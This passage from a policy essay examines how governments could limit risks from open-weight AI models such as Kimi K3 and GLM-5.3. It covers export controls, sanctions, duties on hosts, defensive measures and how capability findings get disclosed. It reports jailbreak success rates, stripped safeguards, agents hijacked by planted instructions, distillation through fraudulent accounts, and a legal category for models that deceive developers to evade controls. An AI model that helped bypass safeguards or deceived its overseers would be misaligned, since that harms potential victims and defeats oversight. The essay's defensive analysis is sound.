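The signatories' case against a ban is stronger on cost. *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites another letter, from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. The letter reported that nearly half of the founders surveyed in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), two House committees reported in November that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A ban would stop law-abiding companies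 from using these models, but hackers abroad would still have their copies.

Anthropic published a reply to the letter in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and said that bad actors "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released, with exemptions for weaker models from startups and universities. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

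Amodei disputes the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's examples all come from hacking. Amodei sells closed models and would benefit if rivals had to withhold their weights, but the evidence on biological misuse supports treating biology and hacking differently.

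Critics say such tests are pointless for open-weight models, because people can remove whatever safeguards the testers approve. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make a dangerous virus and got an answer, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was any good. He replies to the critics that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. This reply is weak, because a closed model's developer can watch for attempts and cut off the customer.

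A review can test a copy whose safeguards the testers have already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also look for faults that endanger the user, since nobody running the model has a reason to keep them. Open-weight models need not be worse than closed ones on such faults. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in CAISI's 2025 evaluation.

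The two sides disagree most about what should follow a failed test. MacCarthy wants a ban on any model that fails. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but once someone has demonstrated harm from published weights, it is too late to withhold the model. If a review covers open weights, reviewers need the power to delay a release based on test results alone. The review should therefore apply only to the few models capable enough to justify that power.

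Some proposals try to make American open-weight releases both safer and more frequent. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers of openness based on how much safety a developer has demonstrated. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading American companies the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate on security threats, if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent evaluation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants safer American open-weight models to be a national priority.

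Better American models would help businesses that now run easily hijacked Chinese ones, but attackers would keep using whichever model suited them. A fixed release schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass models, since failing one would mean breaking a promise to release it.

### Export controls and their choke points

American export controls restrict the supply of goods, software and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department reportedly based its June order against Anthropic on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about military and intelligence users abroad, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models.

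Export controls generally do not cover published software, as Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on some closed weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule likewise excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

A future administration could try to require American companies to get a licence before publishing weights. *Curbing Code*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says controls on AI models could revive a legal dispute over whether the First Amendment protects computer code. Weights are numbers that no person wrote, so courts might treat them differently from source code. Even if courts upheld the rule, it would not apply to Moonshot or Z.ai when they publish from China.

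Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right choke points (places where a government can block something a user or developer needs). For foreign open-weight models, the most promising choke points come before publication, when the developer still needs chips, rented computers and, in some cases, access to a stronger model to learn from.

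Amodei regards chips as the most effective of these. He argues that China makes too few of its own and that limiting the supply limits the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Epoch estimates that no Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations by late October, which gives his argument some support. Stout calls the chip controls "expensive speed bumps" and expects Chinese firms to make up for weaker chips by using more chips and more electricity.

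Developers can also rent chips in another country. The White House alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. The Commerce Department finalised a rule on this kind of remote computing on 16 November and will require additional licences for exports to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

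The remaining choke point is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that the owner of the stronger model is best placed to notice distillation. But Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer, so companies probably need to look for connections between accounts.

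These controls all slow foreign developers, and the delay is useful if defenders use it. They affect careful and careless developers alike, and they do nothing about K3 or GLM-5.3. They may also encourage the practice they are meant to contain. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who calls China's open-weight strategy partly an unintended byproduct of export controls.

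### The Entity List and sanctions

After the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". American companies often need a licence to supply a firm on the Entity List with goods, software or technology. The list doesn't stop an American from downloading that firm's model.

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025. The company later published two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it did not keep its models off American computers.

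Sanctions go further, because they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. The usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts informational materials. Stout points out that courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and it might also cover a free model file.

The effect of sanctions would probably depend on each model's licence. Sanctions could make it illegal for American hosts to sign the separate agreement that Moonshot requires of large companies selling access to K3. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model without dealing with the company. Sanctions would therefore put more pressure on Moonshot, which kept some control over who sells its model, than on Z.ai.

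Bessent threatened these measures over copying, whether or not the copied model is dangerous. A company that trained a hazardous model without copying would not face them.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government has more power than the US government over future open-weight releases, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to AI models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options included barring public release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that the limits might apply only to future models, and that withdrawing a model already released would have no practical effect.

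In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a policy forming by August. Under it, developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

The ministry published draft rules on 16 October under China's Foreign Trade Law and technology trade regulations, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The rules would add 23 AI technologies to a list of controlled exports, banning six and requiring licences for the other 17. The bans are narrow. One covers AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems, and another covers models trained on what Chinese law calls core data.

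The weights of other large models would need a licence if they met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised ability or usage.

ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet the size test, including K3, and none that meets the training test. Z.ai had no model above two trillion parameters, so GLM-5.3 would have needed a licence only under the top-ten test, which doesn't specify which rankings count. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model.

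Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms that China's draft export controls don't cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules take effect, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the ministry has promised easier procedures for new releases, including automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. If officials grant these licences without examining the models, the rules will produce little more than a register of releases. If they test the models first, China will have a pre-release review of open weights, which the United States apparently lacks.

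The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure, but ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors. Either aim would justify withholding weights, but a government mainly interested in protecting technology would have little reason to test how easily a model can be misused.

The draft was still a proposal in early December. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October, and it covers licensing model weights for use abroad, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It is less clear whether the duty also covers posting weights for anyone to download. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. CNAS's *A Closing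 Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. If Beijing does reduce that support, businesses abroad would keep the existing models but get fewer new ones, and they might then depend more on American suppliers.

### Duties on hosts

Governments can affect copies already in circulation mainly through hosts. A host can be located, has a business to protect, and can add filters, monitor accounts or stop offering a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department could act through its programme on information and communications technology and services, which regulates dealings in technology from foreign adversaries. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the programme could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services.

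The article describes two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Stout thinks restrictions like these, on services and transactions, have the best chance of surviving in court.

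Both precedents depend on a supplier's nationality. Just Security suggests using test results to decide which models and uses to restrict, which would be fairer, but a rule under this programme would still leave out American open-weight models. A duty on hosts to test models, filter requests and monitor accounts would address the hazard better if it covered every capable open-weight model on their servers. It would also let businesses keep using cheap models, with protections that the weights alone don't provide.

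Few large hosts now test the public-weight models they offer. An article in Just Security found that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider that had publicly claimed to have tested DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves that to the customer. The article proposes that NIST write testing standards, which hosts would adopt voluntarily at first and the government could later write into its contracts. NIST can't make its guidelines binding by itself, but defence contractors already have to follow one that began as advice.

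Hosts would also need test results in time to use them. The article's author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation with regular evaluations of Chinese models.

A duty on hosts would reach a larger share of users for a large model than for a small one, because most people who want K3 have to rent access, whereas many smaller models run on an ordinary computer. MacCarthy argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where they would be less attractive to ordinary users. But bad actors could find the weights more easily than he suggests, because downloaders can share copies directly and American law doesn't reach hosts in China. State-backed groups such as Vapor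 Panda can presumably afford their own machines.

### Bans on government devices

A government can decide what its own staff may use without any new power over developers or hosts. Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in February 2025, and Texas banned the app from state devices around the same time. The bill that Representative LaHood supported would do the same for American federal devices.

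Bans on government use are easy to justify for DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China. They also make sense for agents that handle official email, given how often CAISI's testers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek. But they don't stop anyone from using the same model to attack the government.

The bans are also hard to apply because companies build products on open-weight models and sell them under other names. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model. An official who has deleted every Chinese app may still be using a Chinese model inside an American product. Departments would do better to ask suppliers which model a product is built on and how they tested it. DoorDash, for instance, told the House committees that it treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

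### What each instrument affects

The table groups the instruments by whether they apply to existing copies, future releases or likely victims. The measures in the last three rows protect people regardless of which model an attacker has.

| Instrument | Existing copies | Future releases | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU order to restrict or recall | Only those the developer or its partners run | Yes, if the developer wants European customers | No |
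| US voluntary review | No | Apparently closed models only | No |
| Controls on chips and remote computing | No | Slow foreign developers down | No |
| Entity List and sanctions | Possibly hosts that need a contract with the developer | May slow the listed company down | No |
| China's draft licences | No | Chinese models that meet a threshold | No |
| Duties on hosts | Those on hosts within the law's reach | The same | No |
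| Bans on government devices | Those in government offices | The same | Government staff only |
| Faster patching and help for small organisations | No | No | Yes, against hacking |
| Strong models for defenders | No | No | Yes, against hacking |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | No | Yes, against some biological attacks |

Most of the political debate in 2026 was about the measures in the first five rows, which do little or nothing about copies already on private machines. The measures in the last three rows also work if the attacker used a closed model or no AI.

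### Protecting likely victims

Installing security fixes quickly removes flaws before any model can exploit them, but AI tools are making this harder by finding more flaws. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and that AI tools probably found many of them. A small company can't read nearly 150 notices a day, so it needs products that update themselves.

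Governments have some power to speed up security fixes. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has set binding deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. It has no similar authority over most private companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and is due to require makers of connected products to provide security updates from December 2027. Until then, much depends on whether manufacturers choose to release updates and whether customers install them.

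Patches don't stop an attacker who logs in with a real password. Uren describes a hacker who used valid login details to enter the systems of Romania's land registry agency, then wiped them and their backups. The property market stopped because notaries could not record sales. There is no sign that AI was involved, but an agent built on an open-weight model could also use a stolen password, as Vapor Panda's agent did in Greece with stolen keys. Changing old passwords and keys, requiring a second proof of identity and keeping a backup offline would limit the damage whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

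Small organisations need this help most, since UK AISI and CAISI judged K3 able to attack small and weakly defended networks. CISA offers them free scans for known flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sends free warnings of suspected break-ins. Organisations have to sign up for both services, and those with no security staff are the least likely to know about them. Governments could reach more of them through the companies that already run their email and computers, or by paying for repairs as well as advice.

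Defenders also need strong models. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give selected security firms and researchers early access to advanced models so they can find flaws in widely used software. This head start lasts until attackers can download an equivalent model. Governments could help by vetting hospitals, local authorities and incident responders in advance, so that companies can safely give them models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had no such arrangement in July.

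Selected access will never cover everyone. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that cheap open models running locally could check for phishing emails and read security logs. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has released the AI security systems from one of its competitions as open source. Many defensive tasks don't require the most capable model, so governments can support open defensive tools and still want a review before developers publish the weights of models that are unusually good at cyberattacks.

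In biology, where defenders gain less from strong models, governments can legally require every company that sells DNA to screen its orders. This would be far more effective than voluntary screening by most sellers, because a buyer refused by nine companies can still order from a tenth that doesn't screen. Sellers abroad would remain a gap, which countries could narrow by requiring the same checks on imported DNA.

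## Who should be told, and when

Protections such as faster patching and DNA order screening work best if the people who run them hear about a dangerous model early. So far, most findings have come out after the weights, with no sign that the testers privately warned anyone who could act. The table lists the main cases. A negative number means the finding came out before the weights.

| Model | Weights published | Finding published | Days after weights | Told first | Who could act |
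|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | 253 | Commerce Department | Hosts, businesses using the model |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | OpenAI, 5 August 2025 | 0 | OpenAI itself | OpenAI, by withholding the weights |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | CAISI, December 2025 | 36 | Nobody known | Hosts, businesses |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 30 or fewer | Nobody known | Hosts, businesses, defenders |
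| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 | Nobody known | Hosts, businesses, defenders |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | −4 | Nobody known | Moonshot, hosts, defenders |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | Z.ai, 14 August 2026 | About −14 | Security partners, some software projects | Z.ai, software makers, hosts |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August 2026 | CAISI, 17 September 2026 | About 20 | Nobody known | Hosts, defenders |
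| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 2026 | Concordia AI, late November 2026 | More than 90 | Unclear (DeepSeek paid for the tests) | Users, DeepSeek for its next model |

Government testers have become much faster. The 253 days between R1's release and the published results include months in which the results reportedly went unpublished at the Commerce Department. For GLM-5.2, CAISI finished testing 22 days after release and published its summary 9 days later. Two private security firms were faster still, with Axios reporting their GLM-5.2 results on 25 June, 9 days after release.

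Developers published the weights of every model in the table, even in the three cases where the finding came out before the weights or on the same day. Only Z.ai changed its timetable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model under its tiered access programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

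### What each recipient can do

The developer of an open-weight model can fix its own hosted service, warn users and change its next model. To reproduce the problem, its engineers need the prompts, the model's replies and the exact version tested. Testers should send these privately, subject to the export rules on sensitive biology. They have little reason to withhold the result until the developer replies, because the developer can't repair copies that are already public. The exception is a problem found before release, which testers should report to the developer at once because it can still withhold the weights.

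Hosts can act within hours by adding filters, watching accounts or dropping the model. They need to know which version the testers used, which kinds of harmful request it answered, and how often. Testers could also share their prompts under a confidentiality agreement so that hosts can check their filters. The version matters because hosts often compress models to run them more cheaply. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to use, and warned that tests on commercial services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

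Reaching every company that hosts a public model is difficult. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so many companies can afford to run it. Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, so none of them has to tell Z.ai. A tester could still reach much of the market by contacting Hugging Face and the larger hosting companies.

People who defend likely targets, such as a hospital's IT manager, need to know only what kinds of system the model can attack, what access the attacker must already have, and which protections would stop it. UK AISI and CAISI gave some of this information when they wrote that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once an attacker had access to them. They could have added that attackers often get in through old passwords and unpatched remote-access software.

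Some defenders need more time than others. A practitioner quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial equipment and connected devices, such as old security cameras, door controls and building heating systems. Owners often don't know which of these devices they have and rarely patch them. The practitioner seems to work in securing such devices, but the point is sound, and these owners should be told first.

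The makers of software with a specific flaw are also defenders. They need every detail of the flaw, because they can't repair it from a general warning that a model is good at finding flaws.

Suppliers of biological materials need either very sensitive detail or almost none, depending on the finding. If a tester has used a model to disguise a dangerous DNA sequence so that screening software misses it, the companies that sell DNA need the sequence to fix the software, and the tester should send it to a few named security staff. If the finding is only that a model answers virology questions well, a short notice is enough, because sellers can do little except check that they screen every order with up-to-date software.

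Governments can patch their own systems, warn whole industries and pay for repairs. Their testing institutes can also rerun a test if they are given the tasks, prompts and set-up. Rerunning it matters most when the details must stay secret, because outsiders then have no other way to check the result.

Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had reported a similar increase, from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench. The institute published its evaluation on 30 October, 43 days after CAISI and about 63 days after the weights came out. If the allied institutes had shared their test results as they finished them, the Japanese government could have warned companies weeks earlier.

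Telling governments about an unpatched software flaw has a serious drawback, because their intelligence services may prefer to use the flaw for hacking rather than have it fixed. A tester who finds a flaw in real software should therefore tell the software's makers at the same time as any government.

The public includes small firms that nobody will contact individually, as well as buyers and journalists who can put pressure on a developer. They need the result, the test conditions, a comparison with other models and some practical advice, but not the method.

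### Results and methods

A report can publish a result, such as that a model can build a working attack on a browser, without publishing the method, meaning the prompts that got it to do so and the attack code it wrote. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the scores, the number of jailbreaks tried and how the testers graded the answers. It does not print the jailbreaks, and CAISI keeps its set of biology questions private.

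Keeping a test's questions secret also keeps the test useful, because a model that has trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISI, which the US government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions, all with possible good and harmful uses, and Scale has run it on about 30 models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They also usually answered questions that they had marked as possibly dangerous. Scale published these results but held back the test data for this reason.

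With a software flaw, the method can come out once the fix is ready. Open-weight models have no such date, so testers need another rule. A reasonable one is to keep a method private for as long as it would help attackers more than it would help people who can repair something. Its effect depends on the method:

- If a model has found a flaw in a program, the details should stay private until the program's makers have released a fix.
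- Correct advice on making a pathogen should stay private permanently, since nobody can repair what it exploits.
- Planted instructions that hijack an agent are worth describing in general terms along with a countermeasure, because the person running the agent wants to stop them.

Keeping a jailbreak secret does little to protect an open-weight model, but the same jailbreak may work on closed models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such flaws universal and point out that whoever finds one now has to report it to each developer separately. A tester who breaks GLM-5.3's safeguards with a new technique should therefore try it on closed models, or warn their developers, before publishing it.

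A drawback of withholding methods is that readers have to trust the testers. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so the comparison would be more convincing if an institute with no commercial interest in the result had repeated it.

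### If attackers already know

Attackers can download and try a model the day it comes out, and some had probably tried GLM-5.2 well before CAISI reported on it. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores at launch. Keeping anything private may therefore seem pointless.

The objection is mostly right about results, and it is a good reason to publish them. A criminal who wants to know whether a model can hack will test it, but the person who looks after a school's computers won't, and will learn of the danger only if somebody announces it. Publication carries some risk, because a report that a model refuses very little may attract criminals who hadn't considered using it. TeamT5's analyst said that Chinese hackers chose DeepSeek partly for its weak safeguards. But criminals can discover weak safeguards in a few minutes of use.

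The objection is much weaker for methods. Some attackers may know a method that most do not, and publishing it would give it to the rest. After Reflection AI's planning trial, for example, a published account of how the one successful person had questioned Kimi K3 would have been most useful to people like those who scored zero. The same applies in hacking, where unskilled attackers rely on tools that others have made.

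If a jailbreak is already on public websites, as all 30 in CAISI's set were, keeping it out of a report protects very little. Testers can check by searching for the method before they decide whether to include it.

### When warnings should start

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about equally good at hacking, became available to download on 16 June. A warning when Opus 4.6 came out would have given defenders 131 days' notice. CAISI published its summary 31 days after GLM-5.2's release.

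Those days matter because repairs are slow. Software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. For a flaw reported on 5 February, that period would have ended on 6 May, leaving users 41 days to install the fix before GLM-5.2 appeared. For a flaw reported on 17 July, it would have ended on 15 October, 121 days after GLM-5.2 appeared.

Defenders had a similar interval after Anthropic's next big advance, Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the model's announcement to 7 April, 143 days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access through Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is the best evidence that defenders can use an early warning, although flaws take longer to fix than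 to find, and most organisations had no access to the model.

GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview by August. The two were close on Anthropic's own test, but Barry found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. By that measure, the warning should have started in late January or February, and defenders would have had even more time.

Z.ai scheduled the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after the model's launch, which leaves software maintainers little time to fix flaws if they are first warned at launch. The company said its security systems and teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 were public at the launch on 14 August, and thousands were still under embargo. If maintainers had 90 days from the launch to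 fix the flaws, their deadline was 12 November, about 76 days after the weights were due. During that time, anyone running GLM-5.3 could look for the same flaws. Z.ai may have reported some of them earlier, which would shorten the gap.

These dates support starting warnings when a closed model gains a dangerous ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal for reporting dangerous AI abilities, likewise recommended starting with the most advanced models, and noted that weaker models might later gain the same abilities. The idea has several difficulties, though.

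Defenders don't know in advance how long they have before an open-weight model matches a closed one. In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released, AISI's internal tests from the previous year put this lag at 6 to 10 months, which implied an open-weight equivalent between August and December. GLM-5.2 arrived after 131 days, 50 days before the earliest of those dates. AISI also didn't publish its range until July. Testing takes up some of the lag too, and if testers had taken 31 days over Opus 4.6, as CAISI did over GLM-5.2, defenders would have had 100 days left. Defenders should plan for the shortest lag on record, and institutes should publish new estimates as soon as they have them.

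On some tasks, open models may not lag closed ones. On 23 November, the Israeli firm A Security published a test in which models looked for flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The best of five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%. The firm included no Anthropic models, and the results partly reflect the system it built around each model. In a test by the company Vals, models attacked simulated company networks. DeepSeek completed 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

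If an open-weight model were the first to develop a dangerous capability, there would be no earlier warning from a closed model. Warnings should therefore go out when any model, open or closed, first shows the capability, and someone has to test the strongest open-weight models before their weights are released.

Too many warnings would also be a problem, because developers release new closed models every few weeks and a small firm notified about each one would soon stop reading the notices. A warning should mark a change in what attackers can do, such as the first time a model completes an attack on a whole simulated network. Testers would have to agree on such thresholds in advance. In interviews for the 2024 proposal, many experts independently said that the existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague.

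Biological threats require a longer warning than hacking, since 131 days is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. The evidence for issuing a biological warning is also weaker. The sensible course is to start early with measures that also help against natural outbreaks, because they are useful even if the warning proves wrong.

Hosts and defenders still need to know what is found in the open-weight model, even after an early warning. Hosts learn from the later finding which safeguards fail, and defenders learn that attackers can now use the ability without a developer watching.

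### Who has to report today

The laws that require reports apply to developers, mostly after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A test showing that a model could cause such harm does not count as a serious incident. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's computing threshold, but meeting the threshold doesn't show what a model can do.

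Article 73 places a separate duty on makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and medical devices. It is not aimed at published weights.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

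California's law covers none of the Chinese models in the table, if Epoch's estimate is right that no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by late October. The EU's duty probably covers the largest of them, but the Vapor Panda campaign shows that this might achieve little. Even if the break-in at the Greek government body was a serious incident under the Act, DeepSeek could report only what it knew, which may have been nothing if the hackers ran the model on their own machines. CrowdStrike knew far more, but the Act doesn't require security companies to report. A victim may have to report a break-in under the EU's cybersecurity rules, but it often can't tell which model the attacker used.

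None of the three laws requires outside researchers to report what they find. California lets members of the public report incidents to the same office. In the EU, an official panel of scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk. A capability alone can justify an alert, even if it has caused no harm, so this is the closest existing channel for the kind of finding in the table. Only the panel can send an alert, so an outside tester would first have to persuade its members.

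Requiring all researchers by law to report dangerous capabilities would be a mistake. Small teams often test models without pay, and the risk of a fine for reporting late, or to the wrong office, would discourage some of them from testing. A legal duty would be easier to justify for government institutes, which have staff, secure channels and public money. A law could require them to notify the main hosts and the national cybersecurity agency within, say, a week of finishing a test, which would have prevented the months of silence over R1.

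### Proposals for reporting flaws

Researchers who want to voluntarily report a finding face a confusing set of channels. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity organisations and groups that keep records of AI incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed. The four systems run by developers belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accepted reports only about those companies' own products, so a researcher with a finding about Kimi K3 would have had to use one of the general systems.

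In 2025, Longpre and several of the same colleagues had proposed that the field adopt standard reports, that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is a working version of the reporting part. A researcher fills in one form, with six required answers, and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident registries at once. The designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and had help from Hugging Face and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long passed warnings about software flaws to the companies concerned.

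FLARE-AI suits findings about open-weight models better than the laws do, because it accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to harm, as well as incidents. A report on Kimi K3 could go to Hugging Face even if Moonshot never replied. But the system mainly connects researchers with AI companies and record-keepers. It has no direct route to others, such as hospitals or sellers of DNA, and somebody would still have to decide which of them to warn and what to leave out of the warning.

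*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that a coordinator in the US government receive reports of dangerous abilities and pass the important ones to the agencies responsible for defending against each kind of threat. The agencies would then have as long as possible to prepare before the news became public. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, nobody can withdraw an improved open-source tool for designing biological materials, and the government responds by following developments and gradually preparing countermeasures. This approach suits published weights well because it doesn't depend on the developer fixing anything.

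The plan built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It was also designed for one country, while the most capable open-weight models now come from China and have users worldwide. A coordinator could also be overwhelmed by reports, as has happened to some extent with the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the volume it receives. According to the proposal, which makes this comparison, unclear definitions would lead companies to over-report.

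A modest version would not need a new law. CAISI, UK AISI and Japan's institute could agree to exchange results when they finish a test, keep a shared list of contacts at hosts, software makers and DNA sellers, and accept reports from outside researchers in FLARE-AI's format. They would have to agree in advance which results to send immediately and who may see the methods. Every host on the list would also need someone to read the messages, and Mindgard's unanswered report to Moonshot suggests this can't be taken for granted.
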